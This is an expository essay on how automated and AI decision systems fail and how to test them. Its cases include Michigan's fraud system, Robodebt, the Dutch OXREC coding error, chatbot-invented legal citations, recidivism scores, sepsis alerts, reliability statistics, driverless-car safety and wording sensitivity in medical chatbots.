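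The claimants also described how a discrepancy became a finding of fraud. The agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as guilt. People then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, which the agency could take from their wages and tax refunds. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that people were fined tens of thousands of dollars and that an audit found the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

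Poor notice also made the system's errors harder to measure. The state auditor found that appeals upheld only 8% of fraud findings, but many people had not received proper notice and couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In the agency's records, an innocent person who missed the deadline and paid would look the same as a fraudster who had accepted the penalty, so a count of successful appeals would have included only a fraction of the false accusations.

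### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an even simpler rule and harmed far more people. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not seem to match, it often divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that average every fortnight.

For example, a cleaner might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and receive benefits for the other half. Her annual income would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She would correctly report no earnings for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the calculation would count A$1,000 of income in each and turn most or all of her benefits into a debt. The method works only for people with a steady income, which people who need unemployment benefits for part of a year rarely have.

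The government also reversed the burden of proof. Officials used to check with employers before raising a debt, but under Robodebt recipients had to find payslips from several years earlier. Those who couldn't, or who never saw the letter, got a bill.

Complaints about Robodebt became public within months of its national rollout in 2016, yet the scheme ran for about three more years. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by the scheme's method for one woman, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. A royal commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

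Someone needed to check a sample of the debts against real payslips to catch this error. The software divided correctly by 26, so it would have passed any test against its specification.

### The Dutch probation service's OXREC

The Dutch probation service incorrectly installed OXREC, a published formula for estimating how likely a person is to commit another offence within two years. OXREC uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, and also classifies the risk as low, medium or high. Probation staff consider the result when they advise prosecutors and judges, and they used OXREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

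The Dutch justice inspectorate reports in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that OXREC's program code swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for people who were not in prison. One of the weights for drug problems was also 0.512 instead of 0.571. Both errors dated from the tool's introduction in 2018. The inspectors ran simulations to compare the categories OXREC produced with those it should have produced.

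| Risk category | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

If the simulated shares held for real cases, about 9,000 uses a year would have put someone in the wrong category for general reoffending. Such an error may contribute to a harsher sentence if the category is too high, or put the public at risk if it is too low.

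Correcting the code would not have fixed all of the tool's problems. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch applied them to suspects and convicted people both in and out of prison. Eleven of the 13 characteristics were also defined differently in the two countries. Unpaid childcare, for example, counted as work only in the Dutch version. The AUROC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in a Dutch validation study.

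The service had also removed the question about migration background, for good legal reasons, and instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It also assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness. Using an average here made the individual predictions wrong, though it may be acceptable for estimating the risk of a whole population. The inspectors also objected to two remaining characteristics, neighbourhood and income, because using them could lead to indirect discrimination by ethnic origin.

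Probation officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and their final judgement matched it in 78% of cases. They might have reached the same view without it, but the software showed them the score immediately before they gave their own judgement. A training podcast also compared the reliability of their unaided judgement to a coin toss, which could make officers less confident about overruling the tool.

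Nobody noticed the swap for about seven years, until inspectors read the code in 2025, although comparing a few cases with the published formula would have revealed it. The service corrected the swap that autumn and suspended OXREC on 12 February 2026. Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026) record in *Het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the responsible minister, when asked in parliament why this took so long, replied that staff first needed new working arrangements.

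Nobody knows how many court sentences changed because of errors in the algorithms used by the Dutch probation service. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) explains that the service's advice always rested on a human judgement, which no one can reconstruct afterwards. Human review is meant to be a safeguard, but here it also made the harm impossible to trace. Recording each officer's view before the score appeared would have helped to show the score's influence.

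Whether OXREC counts as machine learning is debatable. Its weights come from a regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to data, but they don't change in use. The inspectorate considers it AI under the EU AI Act, but the probation service disagreed. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, discusses where the law draws the line between AI and classical statistics. The classification determines which legal duties apply, but a programmer can swap two formulas by mistake in either kind of system.

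### Invented citations in court

Chatbots have brought a different kind of error into the courts. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it, so it can give a plausible name and reference number for a case that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find them. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000.

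An invented case does more damage if the judge relies on it too. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman in Georgia tried to reopen her divorce, arguing that she had not received proper notice of it. The trial court refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. Her husband's lawyer had prepared the order. The woman had to appeal to get a decision based on real law. In 2025 the state's appeals court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, saying it suspected that AI had invented the cases.

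The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025, and it includes only cases that somebody caught. Invented citations are the easiest error in this area to detect, since anyone with access to a law library can look one up in a few minutes. But people without a lawyer may not know how to do that, and they are among those most likely to rely on a chatbot for their filings.

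### Outcomes that nobody observes

Nobody can look up whether a prediction that someone will reoffend is correct, the way they could check a citation. Suppose a program rates 100 defendants as high risk. A judge detains 80 of them until trial and releases 20, of whom 10 commit an offence. The program seems to have been right about half the time. But the judge probably released the 20 who seemed safest, and the 80 in jail could not offend in the community. The number who would have offended if all 100 had been released could be anywhere from 10, if none of the 80 would have, to 90, if all of them would have.

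More data of the same kind will not narrow that range, because the outcomes of detained defendants will still be missing. The missing outcomes can also mislead developers. If judges consistently detain members of one group unless something about a defendant reassures them, the members they release will do well, and a program trained on those cases may underestimate the risk of the rest.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial solution to this problem in bail records from New York City. Chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, and some judges release many more people than others, so the lenient judges' records show what happened to some of the people a strict judge would have jailed. This still leaves out defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain.

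The recorded outcome is also imperfect. Studies usually count new arrests or convictions, which miss crimes that police never solve and include arrests of innocent people. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents have more recorded offences for the same behaviour. The people who make predictions also rarely learn whether they were right. The Dutch inspectors noted that probation officers often don't know whether the people they advised on reoffended.

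### How accurate are recidivism scores?

COMPAS became the best-known example after the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, because an imperfect score can't equalise both measures when the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, as these did.

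COMPAS was not very accurate for anyone, though the dispute about fairness drew attention away from this. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward defendants to people recruited online, who were presumably not experts in criminal justice. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. The pooled predictions of groups of 20 people were right 67% of the time, and so was a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right in about 55% of cases.

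Participants in Dressel and Farid's experiment learned after each answer whether it was correct, an advantage judges almost never have. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison without feedback, and also with longer descriptions more like real case files. In those conditions the statistical tools generally did better than people. So Dressel and Farid's results are a weak argument for unaided judgement, but a stronger one against using a secret commercial formula when a two-line formula that a defendant could check predicts equally well.

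A 2012 review of tools for predicting the risk of violence and other offending covered 73 samples with 24,827 people. According to a press release reprinted in Engineering Evil's *Concerns over accuracy of tools to predict risk of repeat offending* (2012), the tools were good at identifying people at low risk, but the evidence did not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

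The best defence of the scores is that judges are inconsistent too. The differences between New York judges that Kleinberg and colleagues used in their study also mean that a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge hears the case. In their simulations, ranking defendants by an algorithm's prediction could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. These gains assume that the courts would follow the ranking.

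### What judges did with the scores

Judges often don't follow a risk assessment's recommendation. Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes did not fall.

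The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received risk assessment results in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. Following its recommendations automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The trial covered only one county and one tool, and a better tool might help more.

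In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for non-violent crimes. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that the scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores, but overall, neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell noticeably. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. A judge who does this may still understand the score, because young people are more likely to reoffend but many people think they deserve less punishment.

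## Defining failure, setting a target and counting the tests

Unlike the Dutch probation service's tool, most learned systems have no published formula to check them against. Anyone who wants to show that one is reliable has to decide what counts as a failure, what failure rate is acceptable, and how many test cases are needed to detect a higher rate. These decisions are best made before the test, because someone who defines failure after seeing the results can usually find a definition that the system passes.

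### The use and the operating conditions

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions", so a claim of dependability has to specify which respects and conditions it covers. For the wrist program, that means listing the patients, the scanners, the staff who read the flags and the period of use.

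The list should also include how often each kind of case comes up, which engineers call the operational profile. The wrist program's overall accuracy of 86% depended on each clinic sending the same number of images. If the tenth clinic, with the old scanner, sent half of them, overall accuracy would be 70%. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents a method for estimating the reliability of learned classifiers on such a profile.

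A test of a sepsis model shows how much the choice of patients can matter. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a widely used model from the records company Epic on 198,494 hospital visits and stays in Massachusetts. The model scored each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and no doctor saw the scores.

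The model's AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among the 43,247 patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. The difference comes largely from the 135,163 people who went home instead. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and most were presumably easy to rank below a septic patient, which raised the overall figure. For a hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients, 0.75 is the relevant figure.

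### What counts as a failure

Doctors have no single test for sepsis, and American hospitals use several definitions. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is used for official reports on hospital quality, and Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is used for public health statistics. The definitions combine criteria such as organ damage, blood cultures and antibiotic treatment in different ways. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with all three definitions. The last column gives the positive predictive value at a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity.

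| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Base rate | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| ASE | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Depending on the definition of sepsis, a seller could honestly quote an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but not the highest positive predictive value, because fewer than half as many patients meet it as meet Sepsis-3. Sepsis-3 is the fairest test of whether the model learned its task, since the hospitals trained it on that definition. But a hospital that buys the model to improve its official quality reports needs the SEP-1 figures.

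The evaluator must also decide what counts as one test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of the same model that the hospitals had not adapted to their own patients. Counting each of 31,951 hospital stays once, by its highest score, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

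Counting by stay makes the model look better. For patients who developed sepsis, the count included only the eight hours before onset, so it left out any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis mostly had short stays, which left less time for a false alert. Dutta and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two methods, with 0.89 by encounter and 0.84 by prediction. The hourly count is still closer to what a ward would experience, because nurses deal with each alert as it comes.

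A correct alert can also be a failure if it comes after doctors have noticed the problem. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactic acid blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A specification for a warning system should therefore state how early the warning has to be.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

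At a threshold of 9 points out of 100, the model caught 82.4% of the Sepsis-3 cases and raised a false alarm for 19.3% of the other patients. At the base rate of 2.9%, 10,000 encounters would break down as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 239 | 1,874 | 2,113 |
| No alert | 51 | 7,836 | 7,887 |
| Total | 290 | 9,710 | 10,000 |

The model catches more than four out of five sepsis cases, but only about one alert in nine is right because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 33 to 1.

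Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The alerts catch 239 cases early and lead to 1,874 needless checks, or about 8 per case. Checking everybody would catch the other 51 patients but add 7,836 needless checks, or about 154 per additional case. The alerts are therefore better than checking either nobody or everybody if one early catch is worth between about 8 and 154 needless checks.

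To catch one case of sepsis, most hospitals would accept having a nurse spend five minutes on each of eight charts, but they might not accept giving eight patients blood cultures and strong antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation and found the model worth using only where false alarms do little harm. The calculation assumes that catching a case always helps the patient, although doctors would have noticed some of these cases in time anyway.

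### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should depend on how much harm missed cases and false alarms cause. In practice, people often choose it with a statistical rule, such as the one behind the threshold of 9, which is meant to give the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. If a percentage point of sensitivity counts the same as a percentage point of specificity, using the rule amounts to treating one missed case as equal to about 33 false alarms, since there are 33 patients without sepsis for each one with it. Under SEP-1, where cases are rarer, the ratio would be more than 80 to one. These ratios reflect how common sepsis is, not how much a patient suffers from a late diagnosis.

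The same rule gives different thresholds for different patients. It gave 18 for those admitted from the emergency department, a threshold that caught 69.4% of cases but would have flagged more than a third of these patients. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. Each health system then sets its own, so a buyer who sees a sensitivity figure should ask which threshold it belongs to.

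The scores are a poor guide to a patient's risk of sepsis. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the alerts were right.

Hospitals often let staff mute a patient's alerts for several hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alert, and the mute that followed blocked the later correct one. An evaluator should therefore test the model with the muting rules that the hospital will use. The threshold should also be final before the last round of tests, because a threshold chosen to suit the test data will look better than it is.

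### The tolerable failure rate

The limit on failures should depend on the harm they would do in the larger system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of airliners, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates something like 100 million hours. Even at the permitted rate, each of an aircraft's many such systems would have about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet over that time.

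A reliability target needs a suitable unit as well as a number. A failure rate per hour suits a system that is always in control, such as an autopilot. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor may sit idle for years, so its target should be a probability of failure each time it is needed. For a telephone exchange, the share of time it is out of order may be the best measure. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour for flight software, because it is most likely to cause an accident at take-off or landing. A sepsis model needs at least two limits, one on the share of septic patients it misses and another on the number of false alerts each nurse gets per shift.

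The limit on failures can also be based on how well the task is already done. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A stricter limit might prevent the use of a machine that would have saved lives.

### The rule of three

Suppose a seller has tried a program on 26 cases and it got all of them right. The program may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

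(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a program passes all 26 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 11%. A program that gets one case in nine wrong would still pass all 26 about 5% of the time, so 26 successes are weak evidence of reliability for any program that could injure someone.

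To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, the tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 342 years.

Only cases in which the failure could occur count toward the number of tests. A tester who wants to show that a program misses fewer than 1% of fractures needs about 300 fractures without a miss. If 20% of patients have a fracture, finding 300 takes about 1,500 patients. The same test for sepsis, at a base rate of 2.9%, would take more than 10,000 encounters.

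A test with one failure still gives a bound, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two failures it rises to 6.3/n. The tester should plan for failures, because a good system can easily fail a test that allows none. If the requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 and the true rate is half that, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. A developer who wants to pass most of the time needs either a much better system or a longer test that allows a few failures. Extending the test after each failure until the system passes isn't a fair substitute, since it gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

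### When the count misleads

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system stays the same.

Tests are often less independent than they look. Suppose a tester has 3,000 X-rays of only 100 patients. If the program tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the tester effectively has closer to 100 tests than 3,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Rewording a question to a chatbot 30 times has the same effect. The symptom checker described earlier had 25 results that were not urgent enough, all from just four cases.

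Unrepresentative test cases are a more serious problem, because adding more of the same kind doesn't help. If 2% of a clinic's images come from an old scanner that the test left out, the program could get every one of them wrong. Its failure rate in use would then be at least 2%, even if it had passed a million tests on images from the new scanner. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the perceived reliability of one program varies considerably between users, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

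An update in the middle of a test can also invalidate the earlier results. The new version may correct one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. On a strict view, every update resets the count to zero, so a company that updates its model every month could never collect more than a month of evidence. That rule is too strict for a change to the colour of a button, but retraining can alter a learned system's behaviour anywhere, and repeating the old tests shows only that the new version still passes them.

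Finally, the tester needs to know the right answers. Simulation has made it practical to run millions of tests, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on the earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) warn that doubts about the test equipment and the answer key then limit what anyone can conclude. If radiologists mislabel one image in 200, testing a program against their labels cannot show that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 images, however many images are used.

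### Software that nobody could test for long enough

Engineers met these limits long before machine learning became common. In the early 1990s, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nothing available at the time could justify a claim of one failure per billion hours for a complex program. The airliner requirement in their paper excluded software faults. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion soon afterwards.

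Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Common faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take much longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

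A long run without failures is also less reassuring than people tend to think. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. They could reasonably expect a million failure-free hours after such a test only if they had been almost that confident before it.

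They also examined other kinds of evidence that might justify such a belief:

- **A good record.** If a company's method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the chance that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12, or 92%, for someone who began with no opinion. That is far from near-certainty.
- **Two programs by separate teams.** If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But some inputs are hard for everyone, so in experiments the programs failed together much more often than that.
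- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can show that a design meets its formal description, but the description may not match the real world, and a learned fracture detector has none.

Combining these helps, but in 1993 it still fell well short of the strictest requirements. By 2011 some requirements were even stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

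Some engineers concluded from this that failure probabilities for software are wasted effort and should be dropped. Others cited the same arguments to defend certifying software on good working practices alone, without numerical evidence. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views. They consider it a benefit of the method when a calculation shows little ground for confidence in a system before its release, because the decision to release it is then openly a decision about acceptable risk. They also deny having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can practically collect.

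According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general international safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance.

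That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If there are deaths, the fleet must drive until there are enough to estimate a rate. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so getting within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars 400 years, as GlobalSpec reports.

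Waymo's self-driving cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. The company still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would barely be enough for significance. The national rate is also only a rough guide, since it includes motorways and country roads.

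Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show a difference in their rate. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three crashes instead of an expected 58, a difference far too large to be luck.

Waymo's results for single cities vary in strength. Los Angeles and Atlanta both have a 100% reduction in serious crashes. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the 67 million miles Waymo drove, and an average driver would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding them all. For Atlanta, Waymo estimated earlier in 2026 that human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 over the distance it drove there. An average driver would cover that distance without a serious crash about 30% of the time, so Atlanta's result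 is very weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

These are the company's own comparisons, although it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did an independent study. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes than among human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher, though on few miles.

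The researchers' main difficulty was defining a crash. Driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers often don't report a dented door. The researchers read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' cars, only 22% met this standard. Without this step, the driverless cars would have looked several times worse than they were. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

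The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, so the results don't apply to freeways. The cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car. It adds that crashes in which an airbag inflated don't depend on having passengers, and these fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. Empty seats therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference.

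Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, and every change on the roads, may invalidate the experience collected before it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because each version has too few on its own, and relies on separate tests before each release. The combined record is good evidence that the service has been much safer than human drivers on the streets where it operated. It is also some evidence that Waymo's checks on updates work, since a series of bad versions could not have produced such a record, but it can't rule out a serious fault in the next version.

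A crash rate based on only a few crashes can make a driverless car look more dangerous or safer than it is. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If that means three crashes, the true rate could plausibly range from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers is still fair, since it would replace them, but three crashes would be too few to show which is safer.

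### Separate targets for separate properties

A system would need much less testing if doing well on one measure of reliability meant it could be trusted on the others. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford study funded by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined this question. It evaluated more than 500 image models on three tasks: recognising animal species, detecting cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite pictures.

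The researchers measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on somewhat different data, resistance to images altered to fool the model, calibration, and the ability to recognise images unlike anything in training. These five properties were largely independent. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on somewhat different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the ability to recognise unfamiliar images, according to CSET's summary. Methods for improving calibration generally did not improve the other properties.

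The main exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a large, loosely related collection of data and then adapt it to the task. Pre-training raised the combined reliability score by more than 10%, mostly by improving robustness, but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. Using more training data and combining several models also raised the score.

The study covered only images and predates current models. Most of these rely on far more pre-training than the models it tested, so improvements in one property may now carry over to others more often. Buyers should still ask for each result separately, because the combined score can hide a failure in one property. It is the average of the five results, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model with four perfect scores and no ability to recognise unfamiliar images would get 0.8. Such a model, if trained on wrist X-rays,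 might report with great confidence that an X-ray of an ankle shows an unbroken wrist.

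## Testing with varied inputs

A test set normally contains each case in only one wording. But two patients with the same kind of wrist fracture will describe it differently, and one of them may misspell "swollen" or forget to mention the fall. A tester can check whether such differences change the system's answers by giving it several versions of the same case.

In metamorphic testing, software engineers change a program's input and check whether the output changes as it should. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted this method to programs that process language. Its version, CheckList, has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the answer the same, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should move the answer in a particular direction. The last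 two kinds work even if nobody knows the right answer. If a chatbot tells a patient to stay at home, but says to call an ambulance when the tester adds a typing error to the same message, at least one of the answers is wrong.

### Changes that should not alter the answer

A short script can add typing errors or shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question. Rewording requires a person, or a language model with strict instructions. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, for example, has a language model replace a low kidney-function result with "kidneys not great", but forbids it to change any number or core medical fact. A stronger alteration adds plausible but irrelevant details, such as an old prescription. The scoring guide stays the same, so every version has the same right answer as the original.

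A tester can rotate an X-ray slightly, darken it or add grain. Heavy grain can hide a hairline fracture, so a radiologist should confirm that the fracture is still visible in the altered image.

The system fails an invariance test if its answer changes. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical language model changed 59.1% of its answers when the researchers shuffled the options. It had chosen option A for 45.9% of questions, although A was right for only 32.2%. The same kind of failure occurred when the crisis banner disappeared after a suicidal man's message included normal blood test results.

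Stable answers can still be poor. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) compared seven models in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. A compressed version of Qwen reversed its judgements less often than almost any other model, but it scored 1.06 on an index of how well the models extracted relevant facts from rambling patient accounts, against 4.98 for GPT-5.

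### Average accuracy and consistency, on 200 cases

Suppose a tester writes five rewordings of each of 200 triage cases. The chatbot gets 900 of the 1,000 answers right, distributed as follows.

| Versions answered correctly | Cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 156 | 780 |
| 4 of 5 | 22 | 88 |
| 3 of 5 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 of 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 900 |

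Average accuracy is 90%, but the chatbot gets only 156 cases, or 78%, right in all five versions. It always fails on nine cases, and on the other 35 the answer depends on the wording.

The average alone is a poor measure of consistency. If the chatbot failed on the same 20 cases every time, it would answer every version correctly in 90% of cases. That figure would fall to 50% if each of its 100 errors were in a different case.

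A patient usually asks once, so 90% is still the best estimate of the chance that a patient gets the right answer, provided that real patients write like the test. The 35 inconsistent cases matter because patients' wording isn't random. If anxious people, or people writing in a second language, tend to use the phrases that cause errors, they will get bad advice far more often than other patients. The two groups of failures also need different fixes. The chatbot may lack the medical knowledge for the nine cases it always gets wrong, while for the other 35 it seems to have the knowledge but not always use it.

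The share of cases right in all versions falls as the tester adds versions, so results from five rewordings are not comparable with results from ten. Chatbots can also give different answers to an identical question, so the tester should also ask each original question five times. If the chatbot again averages 90% and gets 84% of the cases right in all five repeats, rewording accounts for only 6 of the 12 points between the 90% average and the 78% right in all versions. The 78% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, based on the 200 cases rather than the 1,000 answers.

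### Typing errors and tone in medical questions

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine kinds of change to just over 200 patient messages, including typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, anxious language and colourful language. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Each model advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. The researchers also asked the original questions again to measure how often the advice changed by chance, and subtracted those changes from their results.

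Beyond that chance level, the advice on managing at home changed in about 7% more cases on average, and in 13% more with colourful language. The study's figure counts changes in both directions, although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the effect as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. Changes towards less care rose by 4.6 percentage points. Wrong advice to stay at home, judged against clinicians' answers, rose by 4.1 points, but overall accuracy did not change, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase.

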